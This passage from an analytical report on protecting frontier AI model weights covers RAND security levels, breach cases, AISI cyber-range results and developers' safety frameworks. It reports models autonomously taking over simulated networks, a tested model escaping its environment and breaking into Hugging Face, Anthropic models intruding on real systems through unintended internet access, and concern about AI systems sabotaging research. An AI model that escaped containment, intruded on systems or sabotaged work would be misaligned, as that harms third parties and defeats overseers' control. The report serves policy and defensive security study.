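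The US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, through an alert that the department's security staff had written for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. By the time of the discovery, the group had had access to some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks and had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the department.

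A thief who steals weights would be harder to catch in this way. The email thieves had to keep returning to Microsoft's servers, and each visit left a trace, but someone who has copied a model can run it elsewhere and never come back. The copying would be much easier to notice, though, because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes and a signing key is tiny.

LastPass, which stores customers' passwords, advertised a SOC 2 Type II report when thieves copied its customers' encrypted password vaults in 2022. According to RAND, the thieves exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after the software's maker had fixed it. The employee was one of four engineers with the keys to the backups. An accountant who audits a company's systems has little reason to look at an employee's home computer. An AI developer that limited access to its weights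 to a few people would still need to protect those people's personal devices.

Target passed an assessment against the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. About two months later, thieves who had entered through its heating and ventilation contractor were collecting card numbers from its tills. The assessment covered the systems that handled card data, but the weak point was the route from the contractor's account to those systems. Target's staff also did not act in time on alerts from its monitoring software.

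These cases show that certificates do not guarantee security. They do not show whether certificates reduce the number of breaches. Finding that out would require comparing similar companies with and without certificates, and undetected breaches would distort the result. Stricter rules do not guarantee security either. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, and SL5 is partly modelled on the rules those agencies follow.

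The board recommended updating FedRAMP rather than abandoning it. It also asked the government to set up special reviews of authorised services after serious incidents, and asked NIST to learn from attacks on cloud providers. A benchmark for weights could improve in the same way, but only if developers report their breaches to someone who can investigate them. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

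### Attackers who improve

RAND's scores estimate what attackers could do in 2024. In December 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the AI Security Institute (AISI) experiments behind this advice. AISI, a British government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has AI models attack them without human help.

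The results changed quickly in 2026. The April figures in the table are from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the May figures are from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The December counts are from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Date | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
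|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones, a weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, a network with industrial equipment | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
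| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. It has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

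Zero Energy was meant to be a harder test. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate parts for office work, administration and research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the institute did not deliberately build in any route into the system. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part, and did so through routes the designers had not intended. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

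AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If AISI, which builds such tests, could not foresee what models released the same year would do, RAND's experts could hardly have foreseen it in 2024.

Zero Energy was still easier than a real frontier developer's network in several ways:

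- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The machines ran automated protection software, but no security team watched for the attack or responded to it.
- A setup error let the models reach internal services from the start, although they had no login details.
- AISI turned off one of Windows' protections, which did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates.
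- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

The models also did not have to take any data out of the network. AISI ran the tests without an internet connection and counted a model as successful once it had control. A thief who got that far into a developer's network would still have to get terabytes of weights past any limits and alarms on data leaving the network. The results are therefore evidence about the early and middle stages of a theft.

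#### Which of RAND's scores might rise

RAND's rule puts a defence in the level of the weakest attacker who scores above 1 on its five-point scale. Nevo and colleagues gave these scores to the three weakest categories:

| Attack | OC1, amateurs | OC2, professionals | OC3, syndicates and insiders | Do AISI's results bear on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding access after getting in | 2 | 3 | 5 | Yes, most directly |
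| Finding and using a single unknown flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | Probably |
| Flaws in the access control code | 1 | 1 | 2 | Possibly |
| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | No |
| Direct physical access | 1 | 1 | 3 | No |

The strongest evidence concerns the first row, because the models started inside the network and went on to gain full control. The amateur's score of 2 (a 20 to 40 percent chance) now looks too low for anyone who can use such a model without its safeguards. Raising it would not change any defence's level, because the score is already above 1. Higher scores in the next two rows, however, could lower the levels. If AI lets an amateur find and use a single unknown flaw, the rule would move the defences from SL2 to SL1. Defences against flaws in the access control code could drop from SL3 in the same way.

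RAND's OC1 attacker is an amateur with up to $1,000 and several days, which is easily enough for a median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. An OC2 attacker with $10,000 could pay for almost 60 such runs. RAND's scores assume a single operation, so they become less realistic when attackers can afford many attempts, even if no single attempt improves.

States already score 4 or 5 on most digital attacks, so AI can't raise those scores much. AI could still let a state run more operations at once, because a shortage of skilled staff would limit the state less.

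The levels can still apply when AI makes amateurs more capable, because RAND defined its categories by what an operation can do. An amateur with a powerful AI model might count as OC2 or OC3, and a system that stops OC3 operations would still stop that amateur. On this reading, the definitions still hold, but many more people can mount a serious attack, so a developer that once worried only about amateurs needs a higher level.

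Help Net Security also reports the NCSC's view that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Attackers would need to get around a commercial model's safeguards, but that may not be true for long. The NCSC expects openly published models with abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027, because such models have lagged the frontier by four to six months.

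Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that AI-run attacks have already happened outside the laboratory. It cites a July 2026 incident in which a model being tested escaped its environment, found previously unknown flaws and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booz Allen sells cyber defence to governments and has an interest in alarming them, but the incident is well documented.

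#### Measures that age

The lists of measures become outdated, as the scores do. In its December advice, the NCSC told ordinary organisations to fix flaws in their internet-facing systems within hours. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows two days for critical updates to staff devices and a week for the systems that serve customers. A developer could therefore meet RAND's 2024 deadlines, which were designed to stop criminal syndicates, and still fall short of general advice for British businesses two years later.

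AISI's trend estimates suggest that a revision every few years would be too slow. It measured the length of hacking tasks that models complete with 80 percent reliability, where length is the time human experts would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. At the faster rate, the length would grow more than thirtyfold in two years. AISI warns that the estimate relies on only six tasks of eight hours or more and is not a forecast.

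This is a better reason to revise benchmarks regularly than to abandon them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, argues that the standards and tools to stop AI-run attacks already exist, but that implementing and checking them is newly urgent. Much of his advice, such as continuous monitoring and protecting administrators' accounts, also appears in RAND's lower security levels. A level would be easier to interpret if it carried the date of its last revision, so that "SL3" in a developer's report meant SL3 as of a particular year.

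### What testing can establish

RAND builds tests into its security levels. SL2 and SL3 include outside testers, and SL4 adds repeated automated and manual attempts to get the weights out. At SL5 the company also searches for unknown flaws in its own systems. A checklist can reduce all this to a single item, "red-teaming done", without recording what the testers found.

A red team that reaches the weights proves that a route exists, but one that fails shows only that it did not find a route with the time, money and access it had. Few companies can commission enough tests to learn much more. If three independent attempts fail, an attacker of the same ability could still have a chance of success as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After ten failures the upper bound is still 26 percent, and a stronger attacker's chance could be higher.

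AI may make frequent security testing affordable. If an AI agent can attack a network for a few hundred dollars, a developer can run dozens of attempts before and after every major change to its systems. AISI reports that defenders have already made significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. However, these tests cover only digital attacks, and repeated runs of one model are likely to miss the same flaws.

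Attempted exfiltration gives better evidence on a narrower question. The testers start with the access a thief would have after breaking in and try to send out a harmless file as large as the weights. The result shows whether the output limits hold and whether an alarm sounds. A company can also use these exercises to measure how long its staff take to notice. If they catch 18 of 20 staged thefts within an hour, the company has some evidence about its detection rate, and the value of a clean record depends on that rate. Real spies would be more careful than the testers, so the true rate is probably lower.

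Some attacks are hard to test. A company can check whether staff report a stranger who offers them money, but it cannot threaten an engineer's family to see how the engineer responds. Commercial testers also cannot reproduce the methods that states keep secret, which is why Nevo wants intelligence agencies to test AI systems by attacking them every quarter.

Layered defence is the usual response to attacks that nobody can test. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of breaking any one layer, and the layers are independent, the chance of breaking all of them is 9 percent for two layers, under 1 percent for the four layers of SL4, and less than one in 10,000 for the eight layers of SL5. But if there is a 5 percent chance that one dishonest administrator can switch off every layer, the total risk stays above 5 percent however many layers the company adds.

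Microsoft had two barriers to keep a consumer signing key from opening government mailboxes. The key was supposed to be secret, and it was not supposed to work for those accounts, but both barriers failed. A company can partly check whether its security layers are independent or share weaknesses by giving testers one layer's secrets and seeing how far they get.

### Why failing a benchmark is more informative than passing

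An attacker needs only one open route to the weights, so a developer that keeps them on unprotected laptops has a serious problem regardless of its other security measures. Even a developer that meets every requirement of a standard has closed only the routes the standard covers, and others may remain open.

In another invented example, 20 of 100 companies could stop a criminal syndicate. The benchmark is strict but incomplete, so 19 of these 20 pass, along with 30 of the other 80. Only one of the 51 companies that fail could stop the syndicate, compared with 19 of the 49 that pass. An outsider can therefore be almost certain that a company that fails is vulnerable, but should still think that a company that passes is more likely than not to be vulnerable too.

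Failing a benchmark is less informative if many secure developers fail it because they use equally good substitutes for the listed measures. This is why RAND treats a benchmark as a way to spot companies that consistently fall short, not companies that lack a single item. But a company that finds a strict measure too expensive has an incentive to adopt a weaker one and call it equivalent, so someone outside the company should judge whether it is.

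ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 let a company choose most of its controls, so companies rarely fail outright. A company may also lose certification because of poor paperwork. An outsider learns more from the exceptions in a SOC 2 report than from the auditor's favourable opinion at the front.

Sceptics who think no company can keep its weights from a determined state conclude that developers should prepare for theft as well as try to prevent it. RAND called such planning important but left it outside the scope of its 2024 study. A developer could decide in advance whom to warn, how to find out which model the thief took, and which defences against its misuse governments would need first. None of RAND's five security levels measures whether a developer has made these plans.

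## What developers promise about weight security and what they have reached

Developers make most of their promises about weight security in frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions it will take when a model has them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve frameworks.

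RAND's levels would let readers compare companies' frameworks if each one clearly stated which attackers the company commits to stopping, and from what point on. The table compares eight developers on these two questions. The first two rows describe Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The other six describe versions from 2025, and companies revise these documents often.

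| Developer | Document | Yardstick for weight security | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | RAND's levels, as goals | A model reaches a "critical capability level" |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Its own ASL-3 standard; RAND's SL4 only as advice to the industry | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automated AI research |
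| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Its own "High" and "Critical" standards | A model reaches the capability level of the same name |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | A description of attackers: most cybercrime groups and insiders | Microsoft rates a model as high-risk |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | A description of attackers: a motivated thief without a state's backing | None stated |
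| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | A list of measures | A model reaches a critical capability threshold |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | None | Meta rates a model as high or critical risk |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, 2025 | None | A model shows frontier abilities before release |

Only Google measures its goals on RAND's scale. Microsoft names nearly the same attackers as RAND's SL3, so a reader can place its promise on the scale with some confidence. xAI's wording covers criminal syndicates but leaves out states. Placing OpenAI's "High" standard requires comparing its measures with RAND's one by one. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, so Meta itself judges how much protection is enough.

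Companies' promises are even harder to compare because they take effect under different conditions. Two companies could both promise SL3, but one might have to meet it today and the other only after its models have transformed AI research.

### Google's use of RAND's levels

Google DeepMind (2025) began recommending security levels for dangerous capabilities in February 2025. In the current version of its recommendations, a security level means protection "generally aligned" with RAND's level of the same number. In a footnote, Google says it adopts the goals and principles of each level but not the concrete measures, and it quotes RAND's warning that the lists of measures are not a compliance regime.

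Google does not promise two independent security layers at SL3 or a security team of about 100 at SL4, although RAND lists both. It gives only examples of what each level might involve. SL3 "may include" measures that stop one person from gaining access alone, harden the infrastructure and prevent data from leaving. SL4 may add isolation of the weights and stronger data centre security. Treating the measures as examples is a fair reading of RAND, but outsiders can check a list of required measures much more easily than they can check whether Google would stop a criminal syndicate.

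Google also defines a level that RAND does not have, called Security Level 2+. It starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Google's examples include:

- a dedicated team for insider risk
- background checks for staff with sensitive access
- checks of the training data for tampering
- exercises in which testers imitate well-funded attackers, including advanced persistent threats
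- security staff who look for intruders and can respond at any hour.

Like RAND's SL3, SL2+ addresses insiders and criminal syndicates. The main difference seems to be two-person approval. Google doesn't list measures against access by one person acting alone until SL3, so a developer could reach SL2+ and still let a single engineer copy the weights.

Google recommends SL2+ for models that could be misused to cause severe harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks or large-scale manipulation. For weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model have few or moderate resources and are unlikely to be capable of a theft at the level of OC3, RAND's category for syndicates and insiders.

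This argument assumes that the people who steal the weights are the ones who will use them. A syndicate could instead sell or publish them, giving them to people who could not have stolen them. Google calls a leak of such weights potentially "highly damaging". Google's case for SL2+ is weaker if there is a market for stolen weights, because syndicates would then have more reason to steal them.

Google accepts that states might want the model for cyber attacks. But it expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage after a theft, so it does not think higher security is worth the cost.

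Google asks for stronger security when a model speeds up AI research. A model that has substantially accelerated AI progress needs SL3, because a thief could use it to build stronger models. A model that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, at roughly the same cost, needs SL4, but Google says the whole field must adopt this level of security.

These are recommendations, and Google can accept less security in three cases. It may decide that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. It may conclude that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It may also lower a recommendation if other public models have the same abilities and weaker protection.

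The last of these makes sense for a single company, because guarding a model protects few people if an equally capable one is free to download. But if every developer bases its security on what the others do, the least careful developer sets the level of security for all of them.

Google tests its security infrastructure with simulated attacks and other assessments, but does not promise to publish the results or let an outsider confirm which level it has reached. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April update, welcomes SL2+ as a higher standard than before but criticises the reliance on Google's internal judgement.

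### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's own set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. It is different from SL3, despite the similar name. ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard, which covers misuse by customers, and a security standard, which covers theft of the weights.

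In October 2024, Anthropic rewrote the security standard so that it described the result to achieve and no longer prescribed each measure. The aim was to protect the weights from most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees. States that target Anthropic specifically fell outside it. Anthropic (2026) still shows the plans that it published alongside this change, which it called non-binding:

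- More than one person has to authorise access to the weights. Access is temporary and requires a hardware key and a stated reason.
- Researchers work with tools that do not give them the weights directly.
- Every employee's device runs only approved software.
- Decoys, including fake model weights, alert the security team to an intruder.
- Specialists sweep the offices for listening devices, and testers try to break in physically.
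- A council of executives oversees the security programme, with an approach based on ISO 27001.

Several of these match RAND's SL3, and ASL-3 is ahead of SL3 in some respects. For example, RAND asks for approved software lists only at SL4. When Anthropic put ASL-3 into force in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls in place, including preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights.

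Anthropic's policy falls behind on insiders. Until May 2025, a footnote in the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees under a foreign state's control. Anthropic then changed the footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The policy considered insiders sophisticated if they had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

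That definition includes the people best placed to steal a model. It could also include staff of the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models, depending on how many of them can access the relevant machines. Outside critics and Anthropic's defenders have disagreed about how to read the footnote and whether it excludes only a small number of people.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for the change for each of the two dangers the standard addressed. For biological weapons, it worried about large numbers of people gaining access to a model without safeguards, which it thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on any question, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them changed the overall risk little. For automated AI research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which does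 not depend on theft.

The number of possible thieves is a poor guide to the harm, though, because one thief who publishes the weights makes them available to everyone. A developer also cannot recall stolen weights, whereas it can fix a jailbreak once it learns of it. Anthropic's reasoning is stronger if an insider would probably give the weights to one buyer who keeps them secret.

Because SL3 also covers insiders, a developer that meets ASL-3 in full may still be below SL3.

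### What version 3 of the policy changed

Until 2026, Anthropic tied each capability threshold to required protections. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not implement the protections before its models reached the next level. This promise was still in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which was in force until February 2026.

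Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. RAND's SL4 appears only in the recommendations to the industry. The next table compares these recommendations with Google's, since the two companies worry about similar abilities.

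| What the model can do | Google recommends | Anthropic plans for itself | Anthropic recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with limited means to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | SL2+ | At least ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | No separate threshold | At least ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |
| Speed up AI research dramatically | SL3 | Research into stronger security; full logs of AI development | Roughly SL4 |
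| Automate AI research entirely | SL4, if the whole field does the same | As in the row above | Roughly SL4 |

The two companies set their thresholds differently, so the rows match only approximately. Anthropic counts a speed-up as dramatic when AI progress doubles its earlier rate and AI is a plausible cause. Google's wording is vaguer. Still, the shared scale reveals a disagreement that would otherwise be hard to see. For a model that greatly accelerates research, Anthropic wants the industry to be able to resist attacks by states, while Google thinks protection against criminals is enough.

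Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. It had met the ASL-3 standard alone and at reasonable cost, but doubted that a single company could do the same at higher levels, citing RAND's view that SL5 was not yet achievable. Its tests were also less clear than it had hoped, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Finally, the US government had moved away from safety rules and towards competitiveness. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose.

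It also argued that if careful companies stop while others continue, the world may end up less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The promise to pause has not disappeared, but it now depends on competitors. Anthropic undertakes to delay development and deployment in two situations that involve "highly capable" models, by which it means models that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

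- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and it may stop waiting once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case of this kind. It must then match or exceed their protection.

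Neither situation applies if the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. Many people would call that the most likely case, and it is also the case in which a state seeking to steal weights has several similar models to choose from. Anthropic could still pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so. Its stock-market filing disclosed that it had delayed a training run over theft safeguards, which suggests that it takes this option seriously.

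For weights, the argument about competitors is partly sound. If a spy can steal an equally good model from a less protected rival, strong security at one company does little for the public. It does a lot when that company's model is clearly ahead, because there is no substitute to steal. Anthropic's clause about being in the lead covers this case only for models that have crossed the research threshold, so a large lead in hacking or biology alone would not trigger it.

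Anthropic also replaced firm commitments about future security with public goals in a "roadmap", and it will report its progress toward them. One goal was to launch unconventional research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. By April 2026 it had launched the projects and set more detailed goals for them. Launching a research project is easier than reaching a security level, and outsiders can't yet tell from the launch how much safer the weights are.

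### Who checks

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models' abilities, its protective measures and the remaining risk. The first, from February 2026, covers security controls and has an appendix on model weights.

Anthropic must get an outside review of these reports only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, may also ask for a review. A third party separately reviews each year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the protections work.

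An outside reviewer with access to non-public material can reach a different conclusion from the company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on such material, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. The review did not cover weight security, where outside review would be at least as useful because companies have better reasons to keep the details of their defences secret.

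### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published scores for all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They adapted the criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. For each company on each criterion, they recorded a score, the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

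Under the criteria, a good commitment has two measurable thresholds, one for how dangerous a model is, such as its score on a test of biological knowledge, and one for whether the protection is good enough. If the model crosses the first threshold, the company must have met the second, and it should pause if it can't. For weights, a company might write that once a model can help a novice build a weapon, the security protecting its weights must have withstood testers who start with an employee's login details. Google's table of capabilities and security levels pairs thresholds in this way, but Google says little about how to measure whether it has reached a level.

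Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues count weight security, which they call containment, as part of risk treatment, where the median was 21 percent. That category also covers safeguards against misuse, evidence that a model is safe, and continued monitoring, so its median only roughly indicates how well companies specify their protection of weights.

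A framework that matched the best company's score on each criterion would have reached 54 percent, both overall and for risk treatment. This is the most useful result for judging the companies because at least one of them had already put each of the better commitments in writing, so the comparison does not depend on whether methods from nuclear power suit AI.

Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies wrote, not what they did, and scored the presence of a commitment more than its quality. A company with excellent security but a vague document would score badly. The scoring involved judgement, and the underlying model of good practice comes partly from the same group. The scored versions predate Anthropic's rewrite and Google's SL2+.

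Their criticisms of the wording remain relevant. They objected to phrases such as "as appropriate" at points where a company decides whether to stop. They also warned that companies that measure risk relative to competitors could weaken their standards together. Google's current framework includes a comparison with rivals' security, and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite goes further in that direction than the version they scored.

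A framework can also have legal force. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and allows fines of up to a million dollars for violating it, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A company that promised SL3 outright would therefore take on more legal risk than one that promised suitable measures, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer wording.

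### Which levels the companies have reached

No developer has published an independent assessment of where it falls on RAND's scale. The public evidence consists of four statements from people with very different levels of access.

| Who | When | Assessment | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa Thiergart, co-leader of the SL5 Task Force | May 2025 | Most frontier developers are finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3 | Her own estimate, from contact with the companies |
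| Anthropic | August 2026 | Its protection is insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers | Full knowledge of its own systems |
| Two unnamed people | December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3 | Familiarity with security assessments that are not public |
| Brianna Rosen, former official of the US National Security Council | December 2026 | Neither company is fully at SL3 | Her study of the companies' security practices |

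The December statements come from a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026. Reuters relayed the report in a story that Daily Sabah carried, but said it could not verify it. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters. *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, a Hindustan Times article by Gupta, gives more detail, including the former officials' comments.

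"At or just below SL3" could describe very different levels of protection. A company that has finished only SL2 has little protection against a bribed engineer. One that is "just below" SL3 might be missing a few paperwork updates or the most important control. The assessors may have used either RAND's 2024 benchmark or its 262 controls of August 2026, and they may have looked at every copy of the weights or only some. Even without these details, the reports give fairly good support for the conclusion that nobody with knowledge of either company has publicly claimed it could withstand a determined state.

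Rosen told the Financial Times that even SL3 is "well below what you need" against a state as capable as China. She thinks the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and limit employees' access. They would also need government help, including classified threat assessments. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, put more of the responsibility on the companies. She said they could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". The two views are compatible, since a government that required SL4 would probably have to share what it knows about attackers.

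Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. Gupta reports no reply from OpenAI.

According to Gupta, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 Risk Report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers who use advanced methods. The company said it was investing in stronger safeguards and did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. Companies have little to gain from admitting weaknesses, so Anthropic's statement about its own systems is more credible than most company statements. Its view of its competitors is weaker evidence because it cannot inspect their security.

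The admission is consistent with Anthropic's promise, because ASL-3 has excluded these attackers since May 2025 and the 2026 plan commits the company only to maintaining ASL-3 or better. But that commitment is far below the level the company itself recommends.

Thiergart's estimate, from a talk published as Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, allows a cautious comparison over time. She thought a few very advanced developers might be starting on SL4 and some were far below the rest. She also said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2 and above. If both she and the Financial Times' sources are right, the leading companies went from approaching SL3 to roughly reaching it in a year and a half. But her estimate was informal and covered more companies, and she runs a project that aims to move developers to SL5.

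The same companies' models became much more valuable to steal in that time. The Financial Times report appeared the same week that US officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break some encryption standards. The officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread, but a model that can help find ways to break encryption would be worth far more to a spy agency than one that answers customers' questions.

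### Security incidents at the laboratories

Apart from the weight leaks at Meta and Mistral, the publicly known incidents involve other secrets, unauthorised use of models, or models that broke into other people's systems. These incidents give some evidence about the defences that also protect the weights.

In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI and took details of the company's technology, but not from the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff, but the public learned of the incident only from press reports in July 2024. At Google, which Thiergart describes as a company most people consider a leader in security, an engineer left with more than 500 documents on confidential chip designs. He was an insider with ordinary access, the kind of attacker SL3 is supposed to stop.

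In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at companies that label its training data had exploited a flaw and obtained an API key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the incident, which Anthropic disclosed in its August report. The contractors used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which ran for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took weights or customer data.

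The contractors' route had been open for several weeks when an outsider told Anthropic about it. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes. With detection that slow, a theft of weights would be over before a fast response could help, though the company might have noticed sooner if someone had been copying terabytes of weights.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers three incidents, disclosed in July, in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during security tests. This happened because an outside testing environment that should have been sealed was connected to the internet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that 141,006 test runs had unintended internet access. By his account, Anthropic noticed the problem only when it searched its records after similar events at OpenAI.

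None of these models tried to take weights out. The incidents matter for weight security because every plan for SL4 and SL5 depends on isolated machines staying isolated, and here an unintended connection went unnoticed through a very large number of runs. The environment belonged to an outside company and held no weights, so Anthropic may well monitor its own systems more closely. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the recent cybersecurity incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

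### What stronger security costs in research speed

Google and Anthropic both give cost as a reason for not promising more. Google rejects higher levels for most dangerous capabilities because of their "costs to innovation", and Rosen agrees that the steps towards SL4 could slow the companies' work. Neither company has published a figure for these costs. The only reported experience is Anthropic's statement that it reached ASL-3 at reasonable cost to its operations. This suggests that protection against criminals is affordable, but the cost of the next step remains unknown.

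Thiergart thinks the methods of government secrecy would fail if companies simply copied them. Strictly separating information between teams, as classified programmes do, would in her view reduce productivity too much. US security clearances take too long. Many technical employees are not US citizens, and she doubts that companies could replace them. Engineers also don't want to move to a remote site next to a data centre. She would reuse government methods where they fit and otherwise develop new ones, and she thinks some of the best protection would come from making systems radically simpler.

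A company can roughly estimate how much security measures must lower the risk of theft to justify slowing its research. Suppose the measures slow research by 5 percent, or about 18 days a year, and the company is six months ahead of whoever might steal its weights. Since a theft would wipe out that lead of about 180 days, the measures would be worthwhile if they lowered the chance of theft by at least 10 percentage points a year. If they slowed research by 20 percent, they would have to lower the chance by 40 points, which is possible only if it was at least 40 percent to begin with.

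These numbers are invented, and they may overstate the developer's loss, since a foreign state that steals a model may never compete for the developer's customers. They also leave out the harm to the public, and a developer that ignores this harm will choose less security than the public would want.

Thiergart suggests compensating developers for the difference, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for those that reach a given security level. Neuberger would require them to reach that level. Under either policy, someone other than the developer would have to assess which level it has reached, in enough detail for a government to act on the result.

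## How the EU Code of Practice treats weight security

In the European Union, a regulator can already require a developer to explain how it secures its model weights. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market, to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that frontier models pass. Its preamble mentions model theft and lists securing the weights as one way to protect a model. But the binding article doesn't specify which attackers to defend against or which measures to take, so a provider at SL2 and one at SL4 could both call their protection adequate.

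The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to make such duties concrete. Independent experts wrote it at the European Commission's request, and the final version came out on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the commitments for models with systemic risk, including one on security.

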